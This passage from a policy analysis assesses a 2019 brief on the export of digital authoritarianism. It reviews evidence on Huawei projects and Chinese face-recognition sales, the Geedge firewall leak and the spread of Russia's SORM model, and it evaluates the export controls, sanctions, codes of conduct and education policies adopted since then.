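Their measures of repression are expert ratings from V-Dem, an academic project that scores political systems. In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns, social media monitoring and arrests for political posts all rose after Huawei projects. Carter and Carter put the rise at about 10% of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy for arrests, and at 20 to 25% for the other three. The filtering figure looks slightly high, because their published averages and estimates imply 13 to 22%, depending on the size of the project.

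They report no clear or consistent effect in democracies, where courts, legislatures, journalists and civil society can limit what a government does. In Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient, prosecutors raided the president's offices after he set up a unit that collected confidential personal data, and he disbanded the unit. The estimates for social media monitoring are less reassuring, because they are positive at every project size. For projects of at least $250,000, the estimate for democracies is about three quarters of the one for autocracies (0.205 against 0.275). Most of the estimates for democracies are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the study does not show that democracies are safe from this kind of monitoring.

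Carter and Carter have good arguments that Huawei caused the increase in digital repression in autocracies. Filtering and shutdowns rose more after larger projects. Neither Chinese aid and arms nor the general growth of internet access had the same effect, and the results were similar with Freedom House's scores in place of V-Dem's. But the median project cost only $1.2 million, which seems too little to change repression across a whole country. A ruler may also buy equipment as part of a crackdown already decided on, and the method cannot separate the effect of the decision from that of the purchase if they come at the same time. Some projects were for electricity or university training, and because the contracts are mostly secret, Carter and Carter do not know which projects included surveillance equipment.

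They also found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei projects, after allowing for other differences. Huawei's customers tended to be populous, poor and already receiving Chinese aid. In the raw figures, democracies received about 55% of the money, but only because Indonesia received $391 million. Excluding Indonesia, nearly 70% went to autocracies.

### Who buys Chinese face recognition

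The pattern is different for face recognition. In the 2025 version of the Brookings working paper on this trade, China had the most export deals, with 250, and the United States had 215. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, starting from Feldstein's sources and adding deals from company websites, news reports and a financial database.

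Chinese and American suppliers tended to sell to different kinds of countries. Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy had 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones, while the average mature democracy had 1.6 and 2.4. To check whether China just trades more with autocracies in general, Beraja and colleagues compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots. China still had a tilt of about 22 percentage points towards autocracies and weak democracies, while the United States had none.

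This is consistent with the result for Huawei, because most Huawei projects in that study were for general communications. A telephone network appeals to any poor country, but a system that identifies faces in a crowd is more obviously useful to a government that fears protests.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) raised the chance of a purchase that year by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. They had not started buying more before the unrest, and mature democracies were not more likely to buy when unrest rose. The result is only just statistically distinguishable from zero, and the measure of unrest, which is drawn from news reports, is very broad and includes expressions of disapproval and official investigations as well as riots.

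Countries that bought these systems during unrest later had less fair elections. Beraja and colleagues think a government's decision to tighten control may explain both the purchase and the decline, so they do not conclude that the technology caused it. They found a similar, though less certain, decline where such governments had bought from American firms. Their data show who buys, and when, more clearly than what the purchase does. The data support both Weiss's view that demand comes from local politics and the brief's description of China as the "supplier of choice" for illiberal regimes.

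### The Geedge leak

Polyakova and Meserole gave examples of exported cameras, databases and telephone monitoring, but none of an exported firewall. There is now much better evidence of firewall exports. Carter and Carter cite research that found Huawei equipment capable of deep packet inspection in 72 countries, at least 18 of which had used it to censor the internet. In September 2025, a leak of over 100,000 documents exposed the business of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company co-founded by Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall.

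The research group InterSecLab analysed the documents and found that Geedge had contracts for censorship and surveillance systems with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it could not identify. Geedge was developing similar systems inside China, including in Xinjiang. This is close to the brief's warning that Beijing would export the technologies it had pioneered there.

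According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), the documents also show that after the sale, employees in China manage the foreign systems remotely, and students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences receive data about the client countries' internet users. A government that buys such a system to control its own internet therefore gives a foreign state access to it.

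The investigative outlet Follow the Money and its partners traced links between Geedge and European companies in its supply chain, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025). The French company Thales replied that it had "nothing to do with the surveillance function" of Geedge's product.

The leak is strong evidence of what Geedge sold and to whom. It cannot settle Weiss's question about motives, because InterSecLab describes a company selling a commercial product. It also does not show how much more repressive the clients became.

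### Will the Russian model spread further?

The brief's evidence for Russian exports comes mostly from the former Soviet Union. Kazakhstan has a replica of SORM, the Russian interception system, and new rules in 2018 gave Kazakhstan's security service real-time access to operators' networks. Belarus has had a similar system since 2010, and Kyrgyzstan's system has matched Russian equipment since 2012. Polyakova and Meserole add that every other former Soviet republic except the Baltic states, Armenia and Georgia has at some time adopted parts of the Russian model.

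Two Russian companies, Protei and Peter-Service, are the main suppliers of SORM. Protei's customers include telecommunications companies in Bahrain, Iraq, Qatar, Cuba, Mexico and Venezuela, while Peter-Service has customers in Belarus, Ukraine, Georgia and Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. The brief does not say what these customers bought. Georgia is also among the exceptions to the Russian model, so a contract with one of these companies does not by itself show that a country has copied Russia.

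Polyakova and Meserole predicted that Russia's model might prove more adaptable than China's in the long run. They reasoned that more countries resemble Russia than China in financial resources and technical skill, and that poorer governments could not afford China's system.

The argument about cost has not held up well. Huawei's equipment is up to 30% cheaper than its competitors', partly because of Chinese subsidies, and poorer countries were more likely to receive its projects. Feldstein names Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries that might not have obtained surveillance technology without Chinese loans. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* ranks Uzbekistan as the second-largest recipient of Huawei projects, with about $150 million. Kazakhstan, the brief's best example of exported SORM, is also a client of Geedge, so governments in Russia's neighbourhood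 can evidently combine Russian interception with Chinese filtering.

The prediction seems to hold up better for laws, which cost almost nothing to copy, than for equipment. In 2014 Russia began requiring bloggers with more than 3,000 visitors a day to register with Roskomnadzor and accept duties similar to those of media outlets. Egypt passed a similar law in 2018 for social media users with more than 5,000 followers. Shahbaz describes Russia as the pioneer of the tactic.

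Internet shutdowns, another cheap method, have also spread, but not necessarily from Russia. Carter and Carter report that the advocacy group Access Now counted 78 shutdowns in 27 countries in 2016 and 283 in 39 countries in 2023. India, a democracy, had the most shutdowns in many of those years and had been using them long before Russia began switching off mobile internet across whole regions in 2025.

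## What did the authors recommend, and what have governments done?

Polyakova and Meserole recommend tighter export controls, sanctions, a democratic model of digital governance, a code of conduct and public education. Governments have since adopted policies that resemble parts of all five, though there is no evidence that the brief prompted any of them. The United States has abandoned several of these policies since 2025.

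### Export controls

Polyakova and Meserole wanted the United States and Europe to consider expanding the export restrictions they had already begun. Their argument was that China could match American software but had not mastered chipmaking, and that some of its surveillance equipment used advanced processors and sensors "only produced in the west". That is true only if "the west" includes Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, since Taiwanese and South Korean factories made most of the world's advanced chips. Controls agreed only by the United States and Europe would have left large gaps.

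On 9 October 2019, six weeks after the brief, the US Commerce Department adopted a matching policy when it added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names Xinjiang's police authority, 19 bodies under it and eight companies. The companies include Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the four camera and AI firms that the brief had discussed. The bureau justified the listings on human rights grounds, citing mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. By default, it refuses licences for almost everything, with exceptions such as protective gear against chemical agents.

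The listing restricts these companies' purchases of American parts but not their sales. Hikvision can still export cameras to any government that wants them, so the listing slows the spread of Chinese surveillance only if the company can't replace those parts.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and make advanced chips. These controls follow the brief's reasoning about chips more closely than the 2019 listing does, but they have a different purpose. In its announcement, the bureau justified them mainly by citing China's weapons and military planning, and it mentioned human rights abuses last.

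Policy has moved back and forth since then. The Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026, a new rule let companies apply to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the most advanced, and had officials judge each case instead of presuming refusal. By 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 of these and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which owns WeChat, a service the brief describes as closely monitored. Approval does not mean the chips were sold, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping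 H200s to China.

Also in November, the administration restricted Chinese companies from renting computing power on American chips in other countries, a practice known as remote access. Tang (2026) explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that data centres abroad must now identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives national security as the reason and does not mention human rights.

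The Entity List, which had served the human rights aim more directly, has meanwhile stalled. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that the Bureau of Industry and Security made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. In September 2025 the bureau had extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, which would have covered an estimated 20,000 more companies in China alone. The administration suspended this rule for a year after Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. When Reuters asked in June 2026 why the list had not grown, the bureau did not answer directly and said it used many enforcement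 tools (Malay Mail, 2026).

The size of the H200 requests suggests that Chinese companies still depend on American chips for large AI systems. It is weak evidence about surveillance cameras, because recognising faces in a video takes far less computing power than training a leading AI model. Huawei also makes its own Ascend AI chips, but the bureau warned in May 2025 that using them could break US export rules, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). Polyakova and Meserole wrote in 2019 that many Chinese surveillance products already competed on quality, so chip controls were always likely to work better against China's most advanced AI than against its camera exports.

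In its 2020 brief, CSIS objected that acting against one Chinese company after another was "digital whack-a-mole", which could stifle American innovation and would not stop tools that adapt quickly. Koren and Spicher's account of Tenco Technology shows how much work the approach takes. The company, which had tried to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, was listed in 2019 and then changed its name, so the bureau had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024. Koren and Spicher conclude that the list needs constant updating, which is a reasonable reply to CSIS. But a government that pauses the updates for the sake of a trade truce then loses much of the list's benefit.

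### Europe's rules on surveillance exports

The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, comes closer to the brief's concern with repression. Export rules usually apply to a list of controlled products. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI explains that the regulation adds a "catch-all" for unlisted cyber-surveillance products that may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Earlier EU catch-alls covered only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses.

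National authorities decide whether to allow exports, and they rarely refuse. In 2024 they received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance products, 233 of them for systems that intercept telecommunications. They issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials, compared with 330 authorisations and 20 denials in 2023. These figures come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The low refusal rate does not prove that the rules are weak, because companies may not apply when they expect a refusal.

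*Looking the Other Way* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that Bulgaria licensed surveillance exports to Azerbaijan in 2022 and that Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. Azerbaijan and Rwanda both have a record of using such tools against critics. The European Commission replied that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing, and that publishing exactly what went where could identify the exporters because so few companies are in the business. This is a real commercial concern, but withholding the details prevents outsiders from checking whether the human rights test has any effect. The Commission began evaluating the regulation in June 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

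### Sanctions on regimes and their suppliers

Polyakova and Meserole recommended that the United States designate certain regimes as "digital authoritarian" and impose heavy sanctions on the firms that supply them. They did not explain how this would work, but the sanctions could deter suppliers.

US law appears to have no such designation. US administrations have instead acted against individual companies and agencies. The October 2019 listing is the nearest equivalent, because it punished police bureaus for their conduct and companies for helping them. In November 2021 the Commerce Department also put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on the Entity List. A month later the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime because of its role in the surveillance of Uyghurs.

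The recommendation was far from ready to become law, because the brief's test for designating a regime leaves open how much surveillance counts as mass surveillance, which safeguards are adequate and who decides. Xinjiang would meet any plausible threshold, but Singapore and Dubai are harder cases. Polyakova and Meserole report that Dubai had begun to deploy Chinese surveillance technology and that Singapore aimed to add face recognition to its street cameras. Both are close partners of the United States. Applying the test consistently could oblige Washington to penalise companies that supply its partners, including American ones, but applying it selectively would make the designations look like a list of rivals.

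The brief is also unclear about which suppliers to sanction. In the main text, Polyakova and Meserole want sanctions on firms "not just" in Russia and the United States but also in Europe, Israel and elsewhere. A bullet point a few lines later again starts with Russia and the United States, but then adds companies in "the United States and Europe", repeating the United States and omitting Israel. Neither passage names China, though half the brief is about the Chinese model. They probably meant China where they first mention the United States, but the same slip appears in both passages.

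Company listings avoid some of these problems because officials only need evidence of what one company did and don't have to classify a whole political system. But they do little about a government that can switch to another supplier.

### A democratic alternative

Polyakova and Meserole accepted that sanctions alone would not stop the spread. Countries across Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America were about to build new telecommunications and surveillance systems, and would buy from China unless democracies offered something "compelling and cost-effective". CSIS similarly argued that asking partners to reject Huawei and ZTE equipment was not enough. It suggested that the United States use development finance to help companies from democracies sell abroad, and build on the digital programmes of USAID, the American foreign aid agency.

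The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025. That July, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that sell complete AI packages abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The order is meant to promote American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from adversaries. The program is a way to compete with China, as the brief recommended, but it does not offer a democratic way of governing the technology.

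American export policy is also making it harder to sell American technology in markets where Polyakova and Meserole wanted the United States to compete. The remote access rule of November 2026 adds licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Malaysia and Singapore were the brief's examples of Chinese success in Southeast Asia.

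Even without these obstacles, it would be hard to produce what the brief calls "compelling models of digital surveillance" that also protect civil liberties. Most of the protection comes from courts, legislation and a free press, which a supplier can't export. French law, for instance, stops Valenciennes from using the face recognition in its Huawei cameras. Engineers can build in some limits, such as automatic deletion of footage or a permanent record of every search, but a buyer who controls the system can usually switch them off. If the supplier kept remote control to enforce the limits, it would have access to another country's surveillance data, which is one of the main worries about Geedge, the Chinese firewall exporter.

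Polyakova and Meserole could reply that modest safeguards are better than none, and that a mayor who wants less crime may accept them if the price is reasonable. This seems plausible for buyers in working democracies, but a ruler who wants to watch opponents has no reason to pay for safeguards.

### Codes of conduct

In the brief's introduction, Polyakova and Meserole call for international "rules of the road" on exports of surveillance technology. The code of conduct they later recommend instead covers procedures for dealing with manipulation on social media, common terms of use across platforms and shared rules on personal data. They wanted democratic governments, technology companies and civil society to write it together.

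The first agreement on exports came from the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which the United States launched at the Summit for Democracy in December 2021. On 30 March 2023, the United States and 23 other governments endorsed the initiative's code of conduct. They promised to consider human rights when licensing dual-use exports, consult companies and civil society, share information and good practice, encourage companies to check their customers, and help other states do the same, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023). The 23 included Ecuador, which the brief had described as a buyer of Chinese surveillance technology, but not Israel, which it had named as a country where suppliers were based.

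The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) noted that the code was a voluntary, nonbinding two-page document and that its effect on American licensing was uncertain. The code did have some early results. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023) describes how the United States amended its export regulations to refer expressly to protecting human rights. Burgess and Braverman's *What The Export Controls Code Means For Emerging Tech* (2023) reports that the United States also hosted the first full meeting that September. But a government can stop acting on a political promise without saying so, and it is unclear whether the United States still takes part.

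The United States has left the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. Trump ordered the withdrawal from it and 65 other organisations on 7 January 2026, and the coalition received formal notice on 10 February (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the organisations sought to "constrain American sovereignty", according to TechRadar's *US withdraws from internet freedom bodies it deems "wasteful, ineffective and harmful"*. Komaitis (2026) counters in *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom* that the coalition was the only alliance explicitly committed to defending human rights online. The coalition continues its work and says it would welcome the United States back.

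The closest match to the code the brief recommended is the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Large platforms signed it in 2018, a year before the brief appeared, and the EU later made it part of its law on digital services. Shared rules on personal data have proved harder to agree on. CSIS noted in 2020 that the United States was often at odds with the EU over the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. A transatlantic code would have had to settle that dispute first.

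### Public awareness and education

The last recommendation is about Russian influence operations more than surveillance. Polyakova and Meserole wanted governments to tell the public how foreign states manipulate information and to pay to teach young people "digital critical thinking skills". They cited no evidence that such teaching works.

There is now some evidence on teaching people to spot false information, and it favours long courses. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips helped Americans and highly educated Indians tell mainstream headlines from false ones, but had no effect on people in rural India. Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with about 13,500 school students in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. Students who took a four-month course became better at telling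 true information from false. Four months later they were still better at it, and not only on health, which the course had covered, but also on politics. Their parents improved as well. The Bihar result is encouraging for what the brief proposed, but neither experiment tested people against a real foreign influence operation, so we don't yet know whether such teaching would work against Moscow's methods.

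American policy has gone the other way. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. The White House (2026) then listed the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats among the organisations the United States would leave. The centre, in Helsinki, helps governments deal with disinformation and other hostile acts short of war. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* argues that the administration is giving up cooperation just as these threats are growing.

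Rubio defended closing the State Department office as a way to protect free speech, saying the office had worked to silence Americans. Any government office that decides what counts as disinformation is open to this objection. The objection applies much less to education, because a teacher can show students how to check a claim without the government ruling on which claims are true.

### The CSIS alternative

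Erol Yayboke and Samuel Brannen, who wrote the CSIS brief, share many of Polyakova and Meserole's proposals. They also want to restrict exports of sophisticated surveillance tools to unfree countries, threaten sanctions, and require exporters to report on the human rights impact of dual-use products. But unlike Polyakova and Meserole, they would start with fair elections, a free press and peaceful transfers of power in the United States. They consider the adoption of digital authoritarian techniques inside democracies the greatest long-term threat, because only democracies can stop digital authoritarianism.

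Yayboke and Brannen also propose reducing demand for the technology, especially from police forces in democratic and partly democratic countries. The 2019 brief has no comparable proposal. The idea fits Greitens's finding that high crime makes countries more likely to buy Chinese policing platforms, but police dealing with high crime would need a more practical alternative than Yayboke and Brannen offer. They say little about how to reduce demand, beyond suggesting that the United Nations' principles on business and human rights could guide rules for using AI.

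CSIS discloses that Facebook gave money for its research on the subject. Yayboke and Brannen propose that technology companies lead a coalition against digital authoritarianism, which would suit Facebook. But they also want regulators to be able to fine social media companies that fail to disclose and deal with bots.

Their plan relies even more on the US government than the 2019 brief's recommendations do. It calls for a presidential directive on democracy, a coordinating body in the White House, more work through USAID and support for the Freedom Online Coalition. With USAID closed and the United States out of the coalition, a future administration would have to rebuild much of this before it could try the strategy. The export controls that both briefs recommend have lasted better, probably because they also help the United States compete with China.
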